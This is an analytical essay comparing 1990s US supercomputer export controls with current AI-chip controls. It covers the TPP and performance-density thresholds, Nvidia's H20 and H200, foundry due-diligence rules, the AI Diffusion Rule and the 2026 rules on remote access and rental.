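Soon after the 1996 relaxation, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. The United States asked for IBM's machines back, but after two years of negotiation Russia only moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. A Chinese military research institute also acquired a Sun computer through a Hong Kong dealer, but that machine was returned.

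A Senate subcommittee chairman asked GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, to examine how the administration had reached its decision. GAO found that approved licences had fallen from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, while exports of powerful computers had risen from 301 to 3,330. It mainly criticised the Stanford study, on which the administration had relied heavily. In GAO's view, the researchers had no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. They hadn't estimated what control would cost, and their figure for when sales become hard to track ranged from 200 units to several thousand. They also hadn't assessed what countries such as China could do with the machines, although their commission included that task.

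Goodman replied to the last charge that the US government didn't collect the necessary data, and that the study had recommended collecting it. GAO's witness accepted this at the Senate hearing. The reply is a fair defence of the researchers, but it hardly excuses the administration, which relaxed the controls without collecting the data. The Energy Department finished its own assessment of the nuclear risk only in June 1998, more than two years after the new rules took effect. It concluded that powerful computers could help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests, while a new nuclear state could design a simple bomb on personal computers.

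William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the study against the other charge. He told the senators that the market since 1995 was the best evidence of whether the study's prediction had been right. He had brought an IBM chip, smaller than his fingernail, that would exceed 2,000 MTOPS by itself and was due in products within about a year. He added that computers were not a "choke point" for military production, since the United States had built the weapons in its arsenal with machines below 1,000 MTOPS. The Pentagon's list of critical technologies described high-performance computing as "enabling" for modern warfare, which Reinsch thought was a much weaker claim.

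GAO was right that officials had set the limits without knowing what they were giving up. Nobody could explain to its auditors why military buyers in tier 3 faced a limit of 2,000 MTOPS when the study had judged machines with twice that performance uncontrollable. But Reinsch was also right about where the technology was going, and better documentation would not have changed that. Officials don't seem to have learned much. When the threshold rose to 190,000 MTOPS, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again called for a more thorough analysis to justify the change.

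### What defeated the controls

Mass-market processors did the most to weaken export controls on supercomputers. A supercomputer of the 1970s was a rare machine built from special parts, but by the 1990s many designers were using the same microprocessors as desktop computers. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) explains that these chips were hard to control because firms made them in batches of 100,000 or more, a suitcase could hold tens or hundreds of them, and owners replaced a broken chip instead of calling the manufacturer for a repair. Reinsch similarly observed that the controls had kept big machines that needed a lot of support from the seller out of the Soviet bloc, but had failed with computers that sold cheaply in the thousands.

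Clustering made matters worse, because buyers could connect several permitted computers to get the power of a forbidden one. This was very easy with some chips, such as the transputer, a British microprocessor with built-in communication links. According to the 1994 paper, there was no practical way to stop people from joining several hundred transputers short of physically isolating each one. Other clusters were harder to build. Intel's parallel supercomputers used custom chips to pass messages between processors, and the hardware was "all but useless" without Intel's system software.

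There is less evidence about how far adversaries exploited this. A House committee under Christopher Cox found in 1999 that Chinese users were clustering lower-end American machines. A year earlier, GAO had asked government agencies whether countries of concern had illegally upgraded American computers beyond the limits, and the agencies produced no examples.

Foreign supply seems to have mattered less than the computer industry suggested. GAO found that American firms dominated the world market in 1998 and that their main rivals, in Japan and Germany, worked under similar controls. China's home-built machines reached perhaps 2,500 MTOPS. The larger gap in the controls was the resale of American computers already abroad. Reinsch's staff found dealers in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering machines above 2,000 MTOPS on the internet, and foreign officials told GAO that they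 didn't enforce American rules on resale. CoCom had also dissolved in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each member decide what to export.

Congress tried to tighten enforcement in 1997, after the Russian and Chinese cases. Exporters had to notify the government of sales of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries, and officials had to visit every such computer after delivery. By January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 visits, some to machines that were by then too slow to need a licence. Visits could confirm only a computer's location, because its users could easily hide what it was calculating.

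In 2000 and 2001, GAO, CSIS and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, all recommended abandoning MTOPS. CSIS doubted that any other score would do better, but in December 2005 the Wassenaar members adopted a new score that counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. Computer controls survived, though in the United States they were much looser than in 1991, when the threshold was 195 MTOPS.

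### Spinning machines

Del Sozzo and colleagues use Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery and know-how during the first industrial revolution as their classic example of export controls. Rivals in the United States and continental Europe got the technology anyway, and Britain abolished the restrictions in the mid-nineteenth century. Some of the technology spread through emigration. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, left in 1789 and rebuilt its spinning machines in Rhode Island from memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that a performance gap created by today's controls is unlikely to last long, and that investing in research is a better way for a country to keep its lead.

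This is a lot to conclude from one case. Britain's rivals did catch up, but that doesn't show how many years the ban delayed them, and a government might be content with a delay. One skilled man could also remember how a spinning machine was made and a local workshop could build it, but nobody could reproduce an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine that way.

The Soviet Union is an awkward counterexample. In the early 1990s, after four decades of CoCom export controls, its chip industry had still not made a processor as densely packed as Intel's 386 of 1985. The controls don't fully explain this, since Goodman, Levin and colleagues also blame cumbersome planning and a weak manufacturing base. Soviet designers partly made up for slow components with parallel machines and clever algorithms, which the paper's Russian authors thought had worked very well for high-priority tasks.

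### How far the comparison holds

Some of the supercomputer story applies almost exactly to AI chips. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips is growing about as fast as ordinary processors were improving in 1998, when Reinsch put the doubling time at 18 months. AI chips are now normally used in clusters. The Stanford researchers thought tracking became difficult at several thousand units, and AI chips sell in far greater numbers. Chinese companies alone had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. An official who applied the 1995 checklist to the H200 might well class it as uncontrollable.

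But supply is more concentrated now than in 1998, when plants around the world could make competitive processors. Today's best accelerators depend on a handful of factories. Huawei and other Chinese firms had production capacity equal to about 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025, and Del Sozzo and colleagues cite one forecast that this share will fall to 2.2% in 2027.

The number of machines a buyer needs has also changed, which is probably the most important difference. Reinsch thought "four or five, or maybe ten" computers would meet many of China's needs for weapons work, so a control that stopped 95% of sales could still fail completely. A developer who wants ten thousand H200s for a training run is in serious difficulty if only 5% of them arrive. But anyone who only wants to run a stolen or published model needs few chips, so a control that stops most sales could still fail to stop them.

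The upper limit *A* is also harder to define for AI. If officials are worried about a particular capability, such as a model that can help design a weapon, the computing power it requires should fall as algorithms improve, as it did for the F-22, until ordinary hardware is enough. Chip controls can only delay that. If officials instead want to keep a rival's AI behind their own, no fixed application sets the limit, and they have to keep deciding how large a lead they want.

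## How is the leading edge defined in law?

US law defines leading-edge AI chips mainly by scores that anyone can calculate from the chips' specifications, much as the supercomputer rules did with MTOPS. Separate definitions for chip factories depend more on the size and shape of the transistors than on the speed of the finished chips.

### Total processing performance

The main score is total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

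TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*

Here *M* is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations. Manufacturers usually advertise speed in operations per second, so one can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length.

Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Its score is the same with 8-bit numbers because it processes them twice as fast. If a chip's score varies with the length of the numbers, the highest score counts. AMD's MI325X, a rival to the H200, performs about 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores about 20,800.

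TPP counts only "dense" arithmetic. Recent Nvidia chips can skip some multiplications by zero, and Nvidia often advertises the doubled speed that results, but TPP does not include the speedup.

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get around, because a buyer who can't have one large chip could order several small ones. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H200's processor covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 / 814, or about 19.4.

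Suppose Nvidia cut the H200 into four equal chips. Each would score 3,958, below the main TPP limit of 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4. The law also controls data-centre chips that score at least 1,600 and have a density of at least 5.92, so all four would need a licence. Nvidia would have to cut the H200 into ten pieces to get each one below 1,600, and the buyer would have to link all ten to match one H200.

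### How each rule answered the last

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 only just met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. A chip could avoid the requirement by falling below either threshold, so Nvidia gave the A800 and H800 slower links. The H800 also had much slower 64-bit arithmetic, but it kept the H100's full score of 15,832, more than three times the limit.

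The link-speed test made some sense for training, but engineers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data, or exchange it while calculating. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did this with a few thousand H800s. BIS concluded that chips that the 2022 limits did not restrict could be nearly as good for training as the restricted ones.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old test with simpler ones. (One public comment on the 2022 rule had complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand it. BIS disagreed, but simplified the calculations anyway.) The new rule dropped link speed, added density and created two bands:

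- The upper band, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower band, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Nvidia responded with the H20, a Hopper processor with most of its arithmetic capacity switched off. It scores 2,368, just under 2,400. Its density is about 2.9, just under 3.2, because the law counts the area of the silicon whether or not the circuits on it work. Since link speed no longer mattered, Nvidia could give the H20 links as fast as the H100's, at 900 gigabytes a second. The H20 also has faster memory than the H100.

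The density tests don't apply to chips not designed or marketed for data centres, but the limit of 4,800 does. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, scores about 5,300, so the company made a slightly slower version for China.

In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) justified the change by advanced AI models' need for the capacity and bandwidth this memory provides. The test is again a density. A memory stack is controlled if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, comes to roughly 7. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the older HBM2 standard generally still seems to be exportable, while HBM2E and later standards are restricted.

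This test doesn't apply to memory that is already in the same package as a processor. A Chinese firm therefore couldn't buy the stacks separately, but it could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of the same kind of memory attached. The distinction makes some sense, because separate stacks would help Huawei build its own accelerators, but it left the H20 as a legal source of very fast memory until April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence too. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. This brought link speed back as a test, through a letter to one company.

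In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a ceiling above these limits. To qualify for the new case-by-case review, a chip bound for China must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both new limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. The MI325X is only just below them, at about 20,800 and 6,000. Half of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip that joins two pieces of silicon, would exceed the TPP limit, at about 28,000. The chips must also have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule, which should stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fall just under the limits.

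Officials appear to have chosen the products first and then the numbers. The limit of 4,800 is just below the A100's score, 5.92 is just below its density of about 6.0, and 21,000 is just above the MI325X's score. This is a practical way to write a rule because everyone knows which products it covers. But it doesn't address what a buyer could do with a machine just under the limit, which is what Goodman and his colleagues asked about the supercomputer controls.

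### How big is the gap?

Del Sozzo and colleagues divided the TPP of the best Nvidia chip, the B300 of 2025, by that of the best one that Nvidia could export to restricted countries. The gap was 3.54-fold under the 2022 rule, which allowed the H800, and 23.6-fold under the 2025 rules, which allowed only chips like the H20. It returned to 3.54 once the US government agreed to sales of the H200. (The 2025 rules kept the chip limits of 2023.)

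The first and last figures are the same because the H800 and the H200 use essentially the same processor. The table gives figures calculated from the manufacturer's specifications, except for the B300's TPP, which follows from the ratios above.

| Nvidia chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 |
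| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |
| B300 | about 2,250 | about 56,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 |
| Rubin | about 4,000 | about 140,000 | 3,600 | 22,000 |

The H200 is a much better chip than the H800, with 43% more memory bandwidth and links more than twice as fast, so the two gaps of 3.54 are not equal in practice.

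All three ratios also use a 2025 chip as the baseline, so they compare one rule with another and do not describe what buyers faced at the time. Nvidia's best chip when it released the H800 was the H100, which had the same TPP. By the government's score, the first rule left no gap between the best chip and the best exportable one. The 2023 rule opened a gap, with the H100 scoring 6.7 times as high as the H20.

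Nvidia announced its newest generation, Rubin, with a training speed of 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 140,000. On that basis, the best Nvidia chip now on sale has 8.8 times the TPP of the H200, 59 times that of the H20, and 6.7 times that of AMD's MI325X, the most powerful chip that fits under the January ceiling. Nvidia also quotes 50,000 trillion operations a second for running models, which would raise the ratio to the H200 to 12.6, but that figure depends on compressing data inside the chip and probably shouldn't count as dense arithmetic.

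Part of the increase comes from how the law treats short numbers. The H200 gets the same score at 8 and 16 bits, but Nvidia has devoted much of its newer hardware to 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, Rubin is only about four times as fast as the H200. The larger ratio is a fair measure for developers whose models work well with very short numbers, but it overstates Rubin's advantage for everyone else.

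Price narrows the gap further. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the B300 offered 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. Their ratios also leave out Chinese chips, which American rules do not keep off the Chinese market. The researchers describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, so the gap of 23.6 did not apply to a Chinese company that could get enough of Huawei's chips.

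### How large a lead does the government want?

BIS cites weapons and surveillance to justify the limits, but neither concern determines a specific threshold such as 4,800. The threshold depends on how far ahead the United States wants to stay, and officials have given different answers to that question.

In September 2022, three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" approach, trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said it should now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as fundamental as advanced logic and memory chips.

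The two aims require different export limits. If the best chip's performance doubles every *d* years, a lead of *k* years means the best chip is always 2^(*k*/*d*) times as fast as the best exportable one. At the 1.43-year pace that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for 16-bit arithmetic, a two-year lead is a ratio of 2.6 and a four-year lead is a ratio of 7. BIS would have to keep raising its limits to hold either ratio steady. Under Sullivan's aim, BIS would leave the limits alone or lower them. If it left them alone, the ratio would double every 1.43 years.

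The 2023 rule fits Sullivan's aim, because BIS lowered the highest exportable score from 15,832 to 2,368 while the best chips kept improving. The H200 decision looks more like a return to the sliding scale, because it would give China chips one generation old. When President Trump announced it in December 2025, he excluded Blackwell, then the current generation, and Rubin, which was about to follow.

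But BIS wrote that policy as a fixed ceiling of 21,000. Now that Rubin is on sale, a policy of selling chips one generation old would allow Blackwell, but the ceiling excludes it. In less than a year, the rule has become stricter than the policy behind it. If BIS never raises the ceiling, the result will be close to Sullivan's aim, even though nobody chose it. BIS also seeks a lead in quantity, through a licence condition that ties exports to American sales.

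### What peak speed leaves out

TPP measures how fast a chip could calculate if data always arrived on time. It is a reasonable guide to training performance, although slow links between chips can limit a large cluster. It is a much worse guide to performance when running a finished model.

A language model writes its answer one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers fills 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most 4,000 / 70, or about 57, tokens a second for a single user. The limit is about 69 for the H200 and 48 for the H100. The H20 therefore answers a single user faster than the H100, even though it has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP.

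The advantage disappears when many people use the model at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and apply them to everyone's next token. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in this example. At 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the H20 can produce at most about 2,100 tokens a second in total, a limit it reaches with about 37 users. The H200's limit is about 14,000, which it reaches with roughly 200 users. These figures ignore the memory needed to keep track of each conversation, a requirement that favours chips with more memory. A busy commercial service would therefore much prefer the H200, while the H20 suits smaller groups of users, especially if they want long answers.

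BIS partly addressed this problem in 2026 by adding a limit on memory bandwidth, but that limit only determines which powerful chips are eligible for case-by-case review. The limits for the lower band still ignore memory, so unless BIS sends another letter, a chip built to pass them could have as much bandwidth as its designer can fit in.

The score is also a poor guide to a chip's usefulness for the weapons work that BIS gives as a reason for the controls. Physical simulations, including those of nuclear explosions, have traditionally needed 64-bit numbers. Nvidia has neglected 64-bit arithmetic in its newest chips because AI doesn't need it. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best chip of 2025 was 63 times as fast as the B300 at 64-bit arithmetic, which puts the B300 at little more than a trillion operations a second, compared with 67 trillion for the H200. A weapons laboratory that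 relied on 64-bit arithmetic would be far better off with the H200, which BIS may now license, than with the B300, which it still withholds, although software can partly make up the difference by combining shorter numbers.

TPP is still a defensible choice because an official can calculate it from a specification sheet and a laboratory can check it, whereas a chip's speed on a real model depends on the model and the software. A score that also covered memory, links and 64-bit arithmetic would be more accurate, but it would give chipmakers more specifications to trade off against each other, as Nvidia did with link speed in 2022.

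### The line around factories

BIS also controls the tools that factories need to make "advanced-node" chips. The legal definition covers three kinds:

- Logic chips, which do the calculating, count if the factory makes them with a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one, or if their transistors are not flat.
- Flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, counts if it has 128 or more layers.
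- Working memory (DRAM) counts if each cell is smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, if the chip stores more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or if it has more than 3,000 vertical connections through the silicon.

Officials can verify a transistor's shape more reliably than a node name, because an inspector with a microscope can see whether the transistor is flat or rises from the surface like a fin. Manufacturers use the vertical connections to join the layers of high-bandwidth memory.

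This line is far lower than the one for AI chips. Phones have used 16/14-nanometre processors since 2015, and no phone processor comes close to a TPP of 4,800. The line is low because a factory can use much of the same equipment to make more advanced chips, as SMIC did when it reached 7 nanometres without EUV.

BIS applies the definition in two ways. It lists certain tools by their technical specifications, including machines for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection. It also restricts what suppliers may send to any Chinese factory that makes advanced-node chips, so even an unlisted American tool can need a licence there. The same tool needs no licence if the factory makes only older chips, so a supplier has to know what its customer produces.

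For lithography, the control list covers every machine that uses light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes all EUV machines. For the rest, it estimates the smallest feature a machine can print:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. An immersion machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and has an aperture of 1.35, which gives a minimum feature size of about 36 nanometres. A dry machine with an aperture of 0.93 gives about 52. The limit of 45 nanometres falls between the two. An immersion machine is controlled only if it can also align one pattern on top of another to within 2.4 nanometres. Alignment matters most for the repeated exposures that factories use in place of EUV.

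In December 2024 BIS extended these controls to more foreign tools based on the chips inside them. Nearly every chip factory uses some American equipment, so BIS told suppliers to presume that any tool containing a chip meets the technology test for American control. The presumption applies to sales to certain Chinese factories on the Entity List. BIS generally exempted suppliers in countries with their own authority to control such tools.

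BIS calls these controls "calibrated" and admits that such controls tend to be more complicated than broad ones. A complete ban on chipmaking tools for China would be much easier to follow, but it would affect production of the ordinary chips used in cars and washing machines.

### Chips from unfamiliar designers

A foundry can have trouble telling whether a customer's chip exceeds the TPP limit. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that contracts may forbid the foundry to study the customer's design files, which don't easily reveal a chip's speed in any case. A packaging company may also combine several modest pieces of silicon into one powerful unit after they leave the foundry. Dishonest customers can therefore understate a chip's performance. BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of any product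 with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits.

The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 therefore starts from facts the manufacturers can check. A foundry knows which process it is using, and a packaging company can help establish how many transistors the final product has. If the process is at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, both must presume a logic chip belongs in the upper band of AI chips, whatever its destination. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* adds that they must presume it is meant for a data centre.

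BIS originally allowed three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer vouches for the chip and is either "approved" or "authorized". BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Sony. Authorized designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or a country that BIS trusts, have no Chinese parent, and agree to let the foundry report on them.
- The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
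- One of 24 approved packaging companies confirms the same.

The transistor limit is only a rough substitute for TPP. The H200 has 80 billion transistors, so a chip with 30 billion and the same performance per transistor would have a TPP of about 5,900, above the main limit. ArentFox Schiff, an American law firm, also lists higher limits of 35 and 40 billion transistors, which take effect in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory, as ordinary chips gain transistors.

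The "authorized" category is temporary. Designers originally had until April 2026 to apply for approval, but BIS (2026) extended the deadline to 31 December. An applicant can then remain authorized for 180 days.

In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) left designers in places that need a licence for AI chips with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Those places now include Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says this change will give the government oversight of companies that use factories in third countries. The rule calls the products "Super Intelligence" chips, following an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

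According to a Korean trade newspaper report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), designers can no longer rely on a transistor count from the foundry or the packaging company if they or their ultimate parent are in one of those five countries, or in China, Russia or another country of concern. They can use only the route for approved and authorized designers. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in South-East Asia, dividing an AI chip into parts with fewer than 30 billion transistors each, and ordering them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry.

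The change probably affects many harmless chips as well. A start-up headquartered in Singapore can't become an authorized designer, so it must get on the approved list or have its foundry apply for a licence. A company with a Chinese parent can't get on the list. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi designed a phone processor with about 19 billion transistors, which TSMC makes on a 3 nm process. Under the original rule, a transistor count could have shown that it wasn't an AI chip. On 이's account of the amendment, the processor would now need a licence, however slow it is at AI.

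## Who may buy, own or rent chips above the line?

An H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) wherever it is and whoever uses it, so the rules need other criteria to decide who may have one. When BIS began controlling AI chips in October 2022, it mainly considered their destination, and required a licence to send them to China. A year later it also began to consider who owned the buyer, because a Chinese company could order chips for a subsidiary abroad. Since November 2026 it has also considered who uses the chips, because a Chinese company could rent chips that someone else had bought.

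Each change closed a real gap. The changes also brought more foreign companies under American licensing, including many with no connection to China.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to set worldwide rules for who could get advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, made these chips subject to a licence in every country but exempted some buyers. In effect, it sorted countries into three tiers.

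The top tier was the United States and about eighteen allies. The list on JD Supra includes Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and ten of the European Union's 27 members. Companies in these countries could import very large numbers of chips if they certified that they would not pass the chips on to other countries, even by renting them out over a network. If an order's combined TPP exceeded 253 million, which is about 16,000 H200s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the chips were shipped. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, which still could import almost none of these chips.

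All other countries, from Poland and Portugal to India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, were in the middle group. Each had a cap on ordinary licences of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. Small orders didn't count towards the cap. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, an alert from the American law firm Wiley, a single buyer that didn't go through a distributor could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H200s.

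A company that wanted more chips could apply to become an approved data-centre operator, which meant accepting security and reporting conditions. An American cloud company with the broadest approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% of it in any one middle-tier country. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving large clusters to buyers who accept safeguards. The caps would also have kept most of the world's largest AI clusters in the United States and allied countries, whether or not anyone smuggled chips to China.

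The rule also controlled the weights, or parameters, of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS exempted published weights, since no one can take them back.

The tiers immediately caused trouble with allies. The European Union is a single market, yet a German company could buy almost freely while a Polish one had to share a national cap. The European Commission objected publicly in January 2025, and Nvidia also strongly opposed the rule. Exporters were supposed to start complying with most of it on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

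The replacement took eighteen months. According to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the delay allowed billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to go to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. This is plausible for Malaysia, where the cap would have been tight given the construction under way. It is much less clear how many chips the rule would have stopped, because approved operators could have exceeded the cap and nobody knows how readily BIS would have approved them.

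### H200s for China, on conditions

While the rules for other countries were unsettled, the Trump administration loosened those for China. In January 2026 it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, but an application must meet several conditions to qualify.

One of them limits volume. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount that the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, worked out what this could mean for the H200. Suppose that Nvidia has sold two million of them, 85% to American customers:

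2,000,000 × 0.85 = 1,700,000 sold in the United States

1,700,000 × 0.50 = 850,000 allowed for China

This is enough chips for 85 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations, each using ten thousand H200s. It is still less than half of the two million or more that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered for 2026. To fill those orders under the cap, Nvidia would have to sell four million in the United States.

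The cap is a rather odd way to preserve an American lead. It rises when Americans buy more of an old chip, which has little to do with how much computing power China can safely have. It also applies to each product separately, so exports of AMD's MI325X would have their own ceiling. But it does leave American companies with all the Blackwell and Rubin chips, so the overall American lead in computing power should be much larger than two to one. The exporter must also certify that supplying China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.

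Other conditions apply to the company receiving the chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it needs adequate physical security and a procedure for screening its customers, so that unauthorised people can't use the chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security also wants to know who the remote users are. A Chinese cloud company that buys H200s therefore has to tell the US government something about its clients, and some of them may object.

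Finally, a laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before they go to China. No company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country may control the lab. The lab chooses a representative sample from each batch to test.

The testing requirement also lets the US government charge for chips sold to China, because it brings them into the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia would normally have no reason to send one to China by that route. In December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would take 25% of the value of these sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January he imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, with exemptions for chips that stay in American data centres. The tariff applies to an H200 bound for China when it arrives for its test. This helps explain why an order shipped directly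 from Taiwan to China doesn't qualify for case-by-case review.

### Chinese companies outside China

Suppose a Chinese technology group sets up a subsidiary in Singapore, and the subsidiary orders a thousand H200s for a data centre in Malaysia. Such an order has needed a licence since November 2023 because the buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese, even though BIS did not enforce any licence requirement for Malaysia as a destination before November 2026.

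The AI Diffusion Rule rewrote the paragraph of the regulations that contained the requirement, so when BIS announced that it would stop enforcing the rule, it was unclear how much of that paragraph still applied. Morrison Foerster describes a general lack of clarity after May 2025 about the parts of the rule that had only repeated earlier BIS policy. An exporter who wanted to sell to a Chinese subsidiary had an obvious reason to interpret the announcement broadly.

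The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) ruled out that reading a year later, in its guidance of 31 May 2026. It explained that the ownership requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce the rule had never covered it, and said that exporters should "continue" to apply for licences.

The guidance was more lenient about chips already in place, which "bona fide" data centre operators could keep using and servicing until further notice if they otherwise followed the rules. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, pointed out that BIS neither defined a bona fide operator nor gave any timeline. BIS had good reason to avoid suddenly shutting down working data centres, but a company that had bought chips on the generous reading of the rules couldn't tell whether it was safe.

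The ownership test also had a more basic weakness, because it depends only on where the buyer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. It doesn't catch an independent Malaysian company that buys the chips and rents them all to a customer in Beijing. US law did not treat this as an export to China, so a Chinese company that could not get a licence to buy a chip could still rent it without one. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations, and reaffirmed it in 2014.

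### Renting above the threshold

The rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, in any foreign country, if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parents are in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Computing power is significant above 12 million TPP in total. Since an H200 scores 15,832, the calculation is:

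12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

The same threshold equals about 215 of Nvidia's B300s or 86 of its Rubin chips. Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72, so a Chinese customer could rent one full rack but not two. The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary buyer in Singapore import each year without a licence.

The limit is strict for training, because 758 H200s running at peak speed would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. It is less strict for running finished models. If one H200 can serve roughly 200 people at once with a 70-billion-parameter model, 758 of them could serve about 150,000. That would be enough for a Chinese start-up to run a decent business, but too little for ByteDance or Alibaba.

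According to Wiley, the new rule narrows BIS's old opinion about cloud computing without entirely overturning it. Renting out computing power is still not an export in itself, but using a chip for that purpose can now trigger a licence requirement for the chip. A Chinese company can apparently still rent the same chips inside the United States, because a chip that stays there is never exported.

#### What the operator has to know

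The licence requirement continues to apply after the first sale. If a data centre in Thailand bought two thousand H200s to serve local banks and later wants to rent a thousand of them to a company in Shanghai, it needs a licence, because the change of use counts as a transfer although no chip moves. Morrison Foerster notes that this is true even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original purchase.

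Companies also can't avoid US export controls by building the chips into a foreign product if they know the chips will serve a prohibited purpose. The law normally ignores small amounts of American content in goods made abroad, but this allowance, known as the *de minimis* rule, doesn't apply in that case.

Much depends on what a company "knows". In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, so a supplier can't protect itself by avoiding awkward questions. BIS expects data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's data centres will have to audit their clients for shell companies and subsidiaries with Chinese parents.

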